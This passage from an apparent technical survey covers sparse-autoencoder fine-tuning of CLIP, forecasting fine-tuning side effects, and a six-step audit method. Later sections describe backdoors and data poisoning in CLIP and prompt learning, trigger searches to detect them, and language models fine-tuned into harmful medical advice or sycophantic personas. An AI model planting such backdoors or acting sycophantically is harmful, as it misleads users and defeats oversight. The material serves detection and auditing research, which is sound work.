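where $\delta$ is the change in an example's image vector and $J$ records how each latent's activation responds to a small change in that vector. As long as the same latents stay active, this equals the sum of their squared changes in activation. (SAGA keeps only the most important directions of $J$.)

SAGA therefore penalises the reweighting that SAE-FT allows. This difference makes sense because SAGA has to keep old classifications working as the model learns something else, while SAE-FT adapts the model to one task.

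Faber and colleagues ran the most important control here, replacing the autoencoder's directions with the same number of other directions. On a benchmark of bird species, accuracy was 72.55% with the autoencoder, 71.64% with PCA and 70.68% with random directions. On artistic renditions, the three were within 0.4 points of one another. On CIFAR-100, directions taken from the classifier gave the highest accuracy, 77.34%, compared with 76.08% for the autoencoder. As with SAE-FT, the autoencoder's dictionary is a reasonable choice of what to constrain, but simpler choices often do about as well.

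Several other methods leave the encoder frozen. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) multiplies all the active latents of an image by a factor $\gamma$ and adds the resulting change in the decoder's output to the image vector. Because the decoder is linear, this change is $(\gamma - 1)\sum_k s_k d_k$. The method needs no labels, but it strengthens the schooner and pirate ship latents by the same factor.

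*EXPOSE* (2026) restricts the classifier by masking the latents that best reveal which scanner produced a pathology image, so the classifier has to rely on other evidence. *SALVE* (2025) uses latents to choose direct edits to the weights of a trained image classifier.

*Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning* (Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein, 2026) also uses concepts to guide fine-tuning, but its concepts are parts of objects, such as a bird's long beak, marked on the training images. The method trains the model to base its predictions on these regions. It doesn't check whether the model already had a latent for beaks, so fine-tuning could create one.

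### Sufficient, but perhaps not typical

The SAE-FT evaluation doesn't include a classifier trained on the frozen original encoder. SAE-FT allows both remapping and reweighting, so this baseline is needed to measure how much reweighting adds. Olson and colleagues' linear classifier on frozen CLIP vectors reached 79.67% on ImageNet. They may have used a different version of CLIP, but a similar result with SAE-FT's original encoder would mean that remapping alone produces over three quarters of SAE-FT's gain.

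*Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models* (2026) suggests a good way to train such a baseline. Its method fits a logistic regression to frozen image vectors and uses the class names both as extra training examples and as a starting assumption about the class vectors. With the newer encoder PE-Core-L, it averaged 91.4% accuracy on the standard 11 datasets with 16 photographs per class. Much of that accuracy comes from the stronger encoder. But in the paper's comparison on the same frozen features, more elaborate methods didn't materially improve on the regression.

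Even with this baseline, SAE-FT would show only that existing concepts are sufficient, because ordinary fine-tuning could still reach the same accuracy in another way. Liao, Bao and Cao (2026), in *Reversion, Retention, and Semantic Intervention*, show how easily this can happen. They fine-tuned the last six layers of CLIP and kept the class vectors fixed. They then compared weight changes in the parts of attention that determine what information moves between tokens with weight changes in the MLPs, the small networks that process each token separately.

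For each group, the table gives the share of the accuracy gain that remains when only that group's changes are kept, and the points of accuracy lost when only that group's changes are undone.

| Dataset | Accuracy before → after (%) | Gain kept, attention / MLP only | Points lost, attention / MLP undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial financial charts | 13.59 → 98.46 | 81% / 99% | 0.0 / 1.4 |
| EuroSAT | 46.95 → 97.70 | 87% / 96% | 1.0 / 2.4 |
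| Flowers102 | 78.70 → 99.00 | 55% / 86% | 1.5 / 5.0 |
| FGVC Aircraft | 31.05 → 74.30 | 43% / 68% | 6.1 / 12.7 |

On EuroSAT, either group of weight changes can produce most of the gain, and removing one has little effect if the other remains. Someone who tested only the attention changes could therefore easily conclude that they explain the improvement. A sufficiency test is fairly easy to pass, since even random subsets of the weight changes, as large as the attention group, recovered 26% to 61% of the reduction in classification loss.

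The same applies to remapping. Liao and colleagues kept the class vectors fixed, so their whole EuroSAT gain came from changing the image vectors. CoOp produced a similarly large gain on EuroSAT's base classes by changing only the class vectors. At least for satellite images, then, neither kind of change is necessary for a large gain.

SAE-FT is even weaker evidence about ordinary fine-tuning than these experiments are. Liao and colleagues edited models after normal training, while SAE-FT's penalties affect every training step and may lead to a solution that normal training would never reach. The dictionary's failure after standard fine-tuning also suggests that the two methods reach very different solutions.

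*From Weights to Concepts* (2026) split the attention weights of CLIP's last four layers into their main directions and found that these stayed very stable under both full fine-tuning and LoRA. This stability is not decisive evidence for the opposite view, because what a model does can change greatly while those directions stay almost the same. In Liao and colleagues' experiment, the chart model's attention weights changed by only about 1% and their main directions stayed almost identical, yet accuracy rose by 85 points.

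Some tasks must also require new concepts. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) analyses a small network whose new task depends on a feature it didn't learn in pretraining. The paper proves that fine-tuning can learn this feature while keeping the old ones intact, and that the number of examples needed grows only in proportion to the size of the input. In that setting, a penalty on new features would prevent the network from learning the task and wouldn't be needed to preserve the old features.

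Two-layer networks are far simpler than CLIP, but SAE-FT hasn't been put through a comparable test. Its datasets all involve classifying images by object, land use or texture, which CLIP's training on captions probably covers to some extent. The counting and geometry tasks on which Jia and colleagues' frozen encoder did so badly would be a harder test. If SAE-FT did much worse than standard fine-tuning on those tasks, with a penalty strong enough to keep the overlap high, that would be good evidence that they require something the original latents don't provide.

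## Predicting and auditing the effects of fine-tuning

If adaptation mostly puts existing concepts to new use, the original model's latents should help predict the effects of fine-tuning before training starts. Researchers could use them to predict how accurate the adapted model can become, which other classes it will get worse at, and which tasks will need new concepts. These predictions would take little compute, but nobody seems to have tested any of them properly on a vision model. Auditing a model after fine-tuning is more developed, since researchers have tried most of the individual steps, though mainly on language models.

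### Forecasting the accuracy within reach

To forecast accuracy, run labelled photographs for the new task through the original encoder and its dictionary, and train a sparse linear classifier on the latent activations $h(x)$:

$$\min_{U,\,c}\; \sum_i \ell\big(U h(x_i) + c,\; y_i\big) + \mu \sum_{j,k} |U_{jk}|.$$

Here $\ell$ is the classification loss, and $U_{jk}$ is the weight of latent $k$ for class $j$. The penalty $\mu$ pushes most weights to zero, so each class depends on a few latents that a person can inspect. The forecast is the classifier's accuracy on photographs it wasn't trained on.

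The nearest thing to a test of whether latents can predict fine-tuned accuracy is a comparison of two ImageNet studies. Olson and colleagues' linear classifier on CLIP latents reached 81.85%. In *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, standard fine-tuning reached 81.3% and SAE-FT 82.9%, so a forecast from latents would have been within about a point of both. That is encouraging, but the studies may have used different versions of CLIP, and ImageNet is an easy case.

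A low forecast is harder to interpret than a high one. The classifier may have had too few examples, like the linear heads trained on 16 photographs per class, or the dictionary may have dropped information that the encoder contains. Training a second classifier on the raw activations helps check for the second problem. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* reports both kinds of classifier for several encoders. CLIP gave weaker results than DINOv3 or BLIP (another image-and-text model) with both latents and raw activations, so the dictionary wasn't the only limit on CLIP's accuracy.

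A proper test would compare the forecast with MaPLe's accuracy on each of the 11 datasets in the MaPLe study. Lim and colleagues have released their dictionary, code and raw results, and MaPLe's weights are public, so the test wouldn't require new fine-tuning. To be useful, the forecast should also beat one made from raw activations, which needs no dictionary.

### Forecasting side effects

Fine-tuning can harm a class that shares latents with the classes it trains. Let $\bar h_k(d)$ be latent $k$'s average activation on images of class $d$. A simple measure of the risk that the adapted model will mistake class $d$ for class $c$ is

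$$R_{d \to c} = \sum_k \bar h_k(d)\, U_{ck}.$$

For example, if the classifier recognises proteas by their pointed petals, and thistles activate the same latent, the risk for thistles is high. The car models that MaPLe got worse at recognising would be a good test because their top latents hardly changed, but no study seems to have tried this.

Researchers have tried to forecast the side effects of fine-tuning language models from the training data. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, used datasets that shift a model's preferences without mentioning the preferred thing. They ran the training examples through the original model and averaged its activations at the last token of each example. They then added a multiple of this average to the model's activations as it answered questions such as "What is your favourite animal?":

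$$\tilde a = a + \alpha\, \bar h_{\text{data}}.$$

If the altered model names pandas more often, fine-tuning is predicted to have the same effect. The table gives the percentage of answers from the language model Qwen3-14B that named each target.

| Target | Before fine-tuning | Forecast | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4 | 25.8 | 30.0 |
| The UK | 5.4 | 13.0 | 11.2 |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4 | 22.0 | 98.4 |
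| New York City | 75.8 | 83.0 | 3.4 |

The forecasts for pandas and the UK are close. The one for Reagan gets the direction right but misses most of the effect, and the one for New York is completely wrong. Wang and colleagues tried values of $\alpha$ from 0 to 8 and reported the best result, so the accuracy may be lower when the outcome is unknown. On four other datasets, they forecast how often the fine-tuned model would give unsafe answers. The dataset with the highest forecast, 52.1%, led to an actual rate of 44.85%, while the dataset that led to the most unsafe answers, 47.85%, had a forecast of 45.05%.

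This method uses whole activation vectors, but a version for CLIP could use latents. It would compare each latent's average activation on the training photographs of one class with its average on the other classes. Latents with a higher average on that class are the ones fine-tuning could link to it. If most waterbirds in the photographs appear in front of water, latents for webbed feet and for water would both stand out, and a person would have to decide which the model should use.

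*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) proposes a way to make that decision automatically, also for language models. It assumes that a spurious feature is one that was unrelated to the task in the pretraining data. The pretrained model therefore predicts the feature poorly, which produces unusually large gradients during fine-tuning. This may work for an artificial watermark, but waterbirds and water probably appeared together in CLIP's pretraining data too, so that correlation might not produce unusually large gradients.

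Another option is to measure a side effect in one setting and extrapolate to others. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) fine-tuned language models to adopt a persona, such as a sycophantic one, on questions about one topic. After full-model fine-tuning, the rate at which the persona appeared on that topic often predicted its rate on other topics. The relationship was roughly linear after a probit transformation, which stretches out rates near 0% and 100%. Restricting the updates to earlier layers made the slope steeper. This forecast requires at least one fine-tuned model and uses behaviour rather than latents.

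MNEME, the method in *Reviving Your MNEME* (Kassem, Shi and colleagues, 2025), also needs the fine-tuned model, although the paper describes it as predicting side effects. It trains a crosscoder on generic text, finds the latents that changed, and has a language model sort them into subjects such as chemistry. In tests on three language models that had unlearned hazardous knowledge, MNEME was 92% to 98% accurate at identifying the subjects where benchmark scores fell, compared with 47% for random guesses.

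The results on a harder benchmark are less convincing because the figures are inconsistent. One baseline has 100% precision, and its accuracy and recall are both 46.2%, which is possible only if every subject declined. But MNEME's precision of 91.5% is possible only if at least one subject didn't decline.

### Forecasting where new latents will be needed

A task far from the dictionary's training data should be more likely to need new latents. Similarly, *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) found that adding more typing errors to text given to GPT-2, an early language model, increased the dictionary's reconstruction error and activated more irrelevant latents. The researchers combined these two signs into a score and fine-tuned the model on groups of examples with different scores. Examples with middling to high scores improved its handling of typing errors more than those with the lowest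 scores.

For an image encoder, a high reconstruction error (FVU) before adaptation could mean that only the dictionary needs new latents. Combining this error with the accuracy of a linear classifier on the encoder's raw activations would help show whether the dictionary or the encoder lacks the relevant concepts.

| FVU on the new images | Classifier on raw activations | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
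| Low | Accurate | Existing latents are probably enough |
| High | Accurate | The encoder has the information, but the dictionary lacks latents for it |
| Low | Inaccurate | The encoder may lack something the task needs |
| High | Inaccurate | The encoder and the dictionary may both be inadequate |

The evidence from vision is limited. MaPLe recruited the most latents on satellite images and textures, which differ more from ImageNet photographs than pets or flowers do, but those latents were already in the dictionary. A first test would compute the FVU of the original CLIP on all 11 datasets and check whether it predicts how many latents MaPLe recruited.

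### An audit in six steps

An audit starts from the original model, the adapted model and a dictionary trained on the original. No published study of a vision model seems to have carried out all of the following steps.

1. Run the same images through both models. Include images from the new task, from classes outside it and from ordinary sources. If there is a suspected shortcut, include images with and without it.
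2. Compute the dictionary's FVU on each model before looking at any latent. If it is much higher for the adapted model, train a crosscoder or a new dictionary that covers both models.
3. For each class, list the latents that fine-tuning recruited, suppressed or reweighted. Make a separate list of latents whose weight for the class changed.
4. Remove the listed latents from the adapted model, singly and in groups, and measure the accuracy for each class. As a control, remove random latents that are active equally often.
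5. Repeat the comparison with a dictionary trained from a different random start, and with a second fine-tuning run.
6. Inspect the remainder. Check which images have the largest remainders and whether a classifier can detect the suspected shortcut from the remainder alone.

*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* argues for using the original dictionary unchanged because any difference in the latents must then come from the model, not from retraining the dictionary. That is true, but the difference may still be only a rotation. The FVU check guards against the worst cases. No study has established a cut-off for it, although the 0.25 after SAE-FT is clearly acceptable and the 1.28 after standard fine-tuning clearly isn't.

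A low FVU doesn't guarantee useful latents either. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained dictionaries on original and fine-tuned language models and used the dictionaries' latents to recognise machine-written text. The dictionaries for the fine-tuned models had much lower reconstruction errors on average, but those for the original models were far better at the task.

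The best example of the controls comes from language models. In *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*, Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to train models on harmful medical advice. Before this training, the smallest model (0.5 billion parameters) recommended urgent care for 29% of 93 prompts describing emergencies. The training lowered this rate by 9 to 29 percentage points (95% interval). The rate didn't change significantly in a "placebo" model trained the same way on correct advice, so the drop was due to the harmful content and not just to further training.

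To find out where the change took place, they replaced the harmful model's activations at the third-to-last layer with those of the original model. This raised the urgent-care rate by 11.8 points, while the same replacement at an early layer had no significant effect. The results were stable across three fine-tuning runs. For an image model, the equivalent placebo would be fine-tuning on similar photographs without the suspected correlation.

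### A worked case: birds and backgrounds

Suppose a conservation group fine-tunes CLIP to separate waterbirds from landbirds, and nearly all the waterbirds in its training photographs are in front of water. The model could learn to rely on the water. *Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations* (2025) shows a classifier that mistakes a landbird for a waterbird because of the water behind it. But *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) used the same benchmark and found that DINOv2, SigLIP and another vision transformer didn't seem to pick up the correlation.

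All the numbers in this example are invented. The auditor tests both models on equal numbers of photographs for each combination of bird and background. The FVU is 0.20 for the original model and 0.24 for the adapted one, so the original latents are still usable. As in the protea example, the dictionary covers the final image vector, and each contribution is activation times weight. The table shows the contributions for a landbird photographed in front of water. Positive weights favour "waterbird" and negative ones favour "landbird". The offset and remainder are zero.

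| Latent | Activation, before → after | Weight, before → after | Contribution, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rippled water | 3.0 → 3.2 | 0.05 → 0.40 | 0.15 → 1.28 |
| Reeds | 0 → 0.8 | 0.10 → 0.20 | 0 → 0.16 |
| Perching feet | 2.0 → 2.0 | −0.40 → −0.30 | −0.80 → −0.60 |
| Stout beak | 1.0 → 0 | −0.30 → −0.30 | −0.30 → 0 |
| Total | | | −0.95 → 0.84 |

The original model labels the bird correctly and the adapted model doesn't. Fine-tuning recruited the reeds latent and suppressed the stout-beak latent, but the main cause of the error is the weight on the rippled-water latent, whose activation hardly changed. Sorting the latents by change in activation would rank rippled water below the other two. If the auditor removes the water latent, the total falls to −0.44 and the label is correct again. Restoring the beak latent instead lowers the total only to 0.54, so the label stays wrong.

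One photograph could be a fluke, so the auditor repeats the removal on the whole test set.

| Photographs | Original model (% correct) | Adapted model (% correct) | Adapted, water latent removed (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, water behind | 80 | 98 | 92 |
| Waterbirds, land behind | 76 | 70 | 70 |
| Landbirds, land behind | 82 | 98 | 98 |
| Landbirds, water behind | 78 | 66 | 89 |

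Removing random latents changes every figure by less than a point. The water latent therefore explains most of the errors on landbirds in front of water, but none of the errors on waterbirds in front of land. Another latent, perhaps for trees, must contribute to the waterbird errors, so the auditor goes back to the list.

A second fine-tuning run gives the water latent a weight of 0.37, close to the first run's 0.40. A placebo run on photographs with balanced backgrounds gives it only 0.08, which ties the increase to the unbalanced training data. A reseeded dictionary has separate latents for rippled and calm water, and the auditor has to remove both to get the same improvement. A linear classifier that tries to identify the background from the adapted model's remainder is right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so the dictionary has captured most of what such a classifier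 could learn about the background. If the figure were 90%, the auditor couldn't rule out a second background shortcut outside the dictionary.

### What an audit can miss

An auditor who has only the adapted model can notice what fine-tuning added but will find it hard to notice what it suppressed. Ciaperoni and colleagues trained one dictionary on activations from both the original and the harmful medical model, and ranked its latents by how much their average activation had changed. Eight of the 20 most changed latents had become weaker, including one for acute injuries, burns and toxic exposures. None of these eight was among the adapted model's 20 most active latents, whereas the two latents that fine-tuning had introduced were its most active and second most active.

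This is partly true by construction, since a weakened latent is less likely to rank among the most active. The counts also come from one small language model and 400 prompts. The practical point still holds for image models. In the bird example, the stout beak latent is inactive after fine-tuning, and only the original model's activations show that it used to respond to this photograph.

Comparing both models doesn't help if the test images never activate the relevant latent. A backdoor is an extreme case, in which someone trains the model to choose a particular class whenever an image contains a secret pattern, called a trigger. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) cites earlier work in which poisoning 0.01% of CLIP's training examples was enough to create a backdoor. Ordinary images would not activate a latent for the trigger in either model, and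 a dictionary trained only on such images would probably not contain that latent. The paper found that standard outlier detection identifies the poisoned examples with high accuracy, but this requires access to the training data.

The change may also be outside the image encoder. *CLIP-Inspector* (Jindal, Anand and colleagues, 2026) studied backdoors in conditional prompt learning. An attacker can train the small network that computes the extra text tokens to produce very different tokens when an image contains the trigger, which moves the text vectors towards the attacker's chosen class. Both encoders stay frozen and the trigger hardly changes the image vector, so a dictionary of image latents would have very little to detect.

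Their method searches for the trigger instead. For each class $c$, it looks for one faint pattern $\delta$ that makes unrelated photographs look like that class to the model:

$$\max_{\delta}\; \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} \Big[\, l_c(x+\delta) - \max_{c' \neq c} l_{c'}(x+\delta) \Big] \quad \text{with every pixel change at most } 4/255.$$

Here $l_c$ is the score for class $c$, and $D$ is a set of 1,000 unlabelled photographs. The method reports a backdoor if the search works unusually well for one class. It classified 47 of 50 models correctly. However, the experiment covered ten datasets, with four attacks and one clean model for each, so calling every model backdoored would probably have been right for 40 of them. A fairer measure is how well the method's score separates backdoored models from clean ones, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The method reached 0.973 on this measure, against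 0.687 for the better of two older methods.

Jindal and colleagues assume that the auditor has the model's weights and a list of possible target classes. Their search also covers only faint pixel changes, so it might miss a backdoor triggered by an ordinary object, such as a particular hat.

### Dictionaries and simpler methods

No study seems to have used a dictionary to find a backdoor in a fine-tuned CLIP model. The closest work is *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026), which uses a small language model to compare two kinds of dictionary, a crosscoder and a sparse autoencoder trained directly on the difference between the base and fine-tuned models' activations.

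Dictionaries have been used more to find spurious features in vision models, though not to compare models before and after fine-tuning. *BlueGlass* (2025) manually inspected the images that activate each latent of the object detector Grounding DINO and found one latent that responds strongly to hands and appears to encode a spurious correlation. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) automates the search by looking for latents that a model relies on for a class but that rarely occur with that class in unbiased images. It found examples for "freight car" and "hummingbird" in a vision transformer trained on ImageNet. Running this search before and after fine-tuning would show which spurious features were new.

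Simpler methods can also find shortcuts. In the bird example, the drop in accuracy on landbirds in front of water reveals the problem without any latents. The dictionary would be more useful if nobody had thought to test the background. Even then, an auditor could remove image tokens one at a time and measure the effect on the prediction. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (Kang, 2025) used this method and identified watermarks and background artefacts as common shortcuts on ImageNet. The method shows which regions of the image affect the prediction, but not which properties of those regions matter.

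Studies comparing dictionaries with simpler methods have used language models, and their results are mixed. The delta-crosscoder of Kassem and colleagues beat earlier dictionary methods on ten models with known fine-tuned behaviours, but only matched a method that examines activation differences without a dictionary. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compared texts written by different models. Its dictionary method found larger differences, at lower cost, than two methods that ask a language model to describe the differences. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) is less favourable to dictionary methods.

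The measure of success may explain part of this disagreement. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* scores a proposed difference by how much more often it occurs in one model's texts than in the other's. Its dictionary method selects latents by almost the same criterion, which gives that method an advantage. For image models, a fairer comparison would be to plant a known shortcut during fine-tuning, give auditors either a dictionary or simpler tools, and record how often and how quickly each group finds the shortcut.
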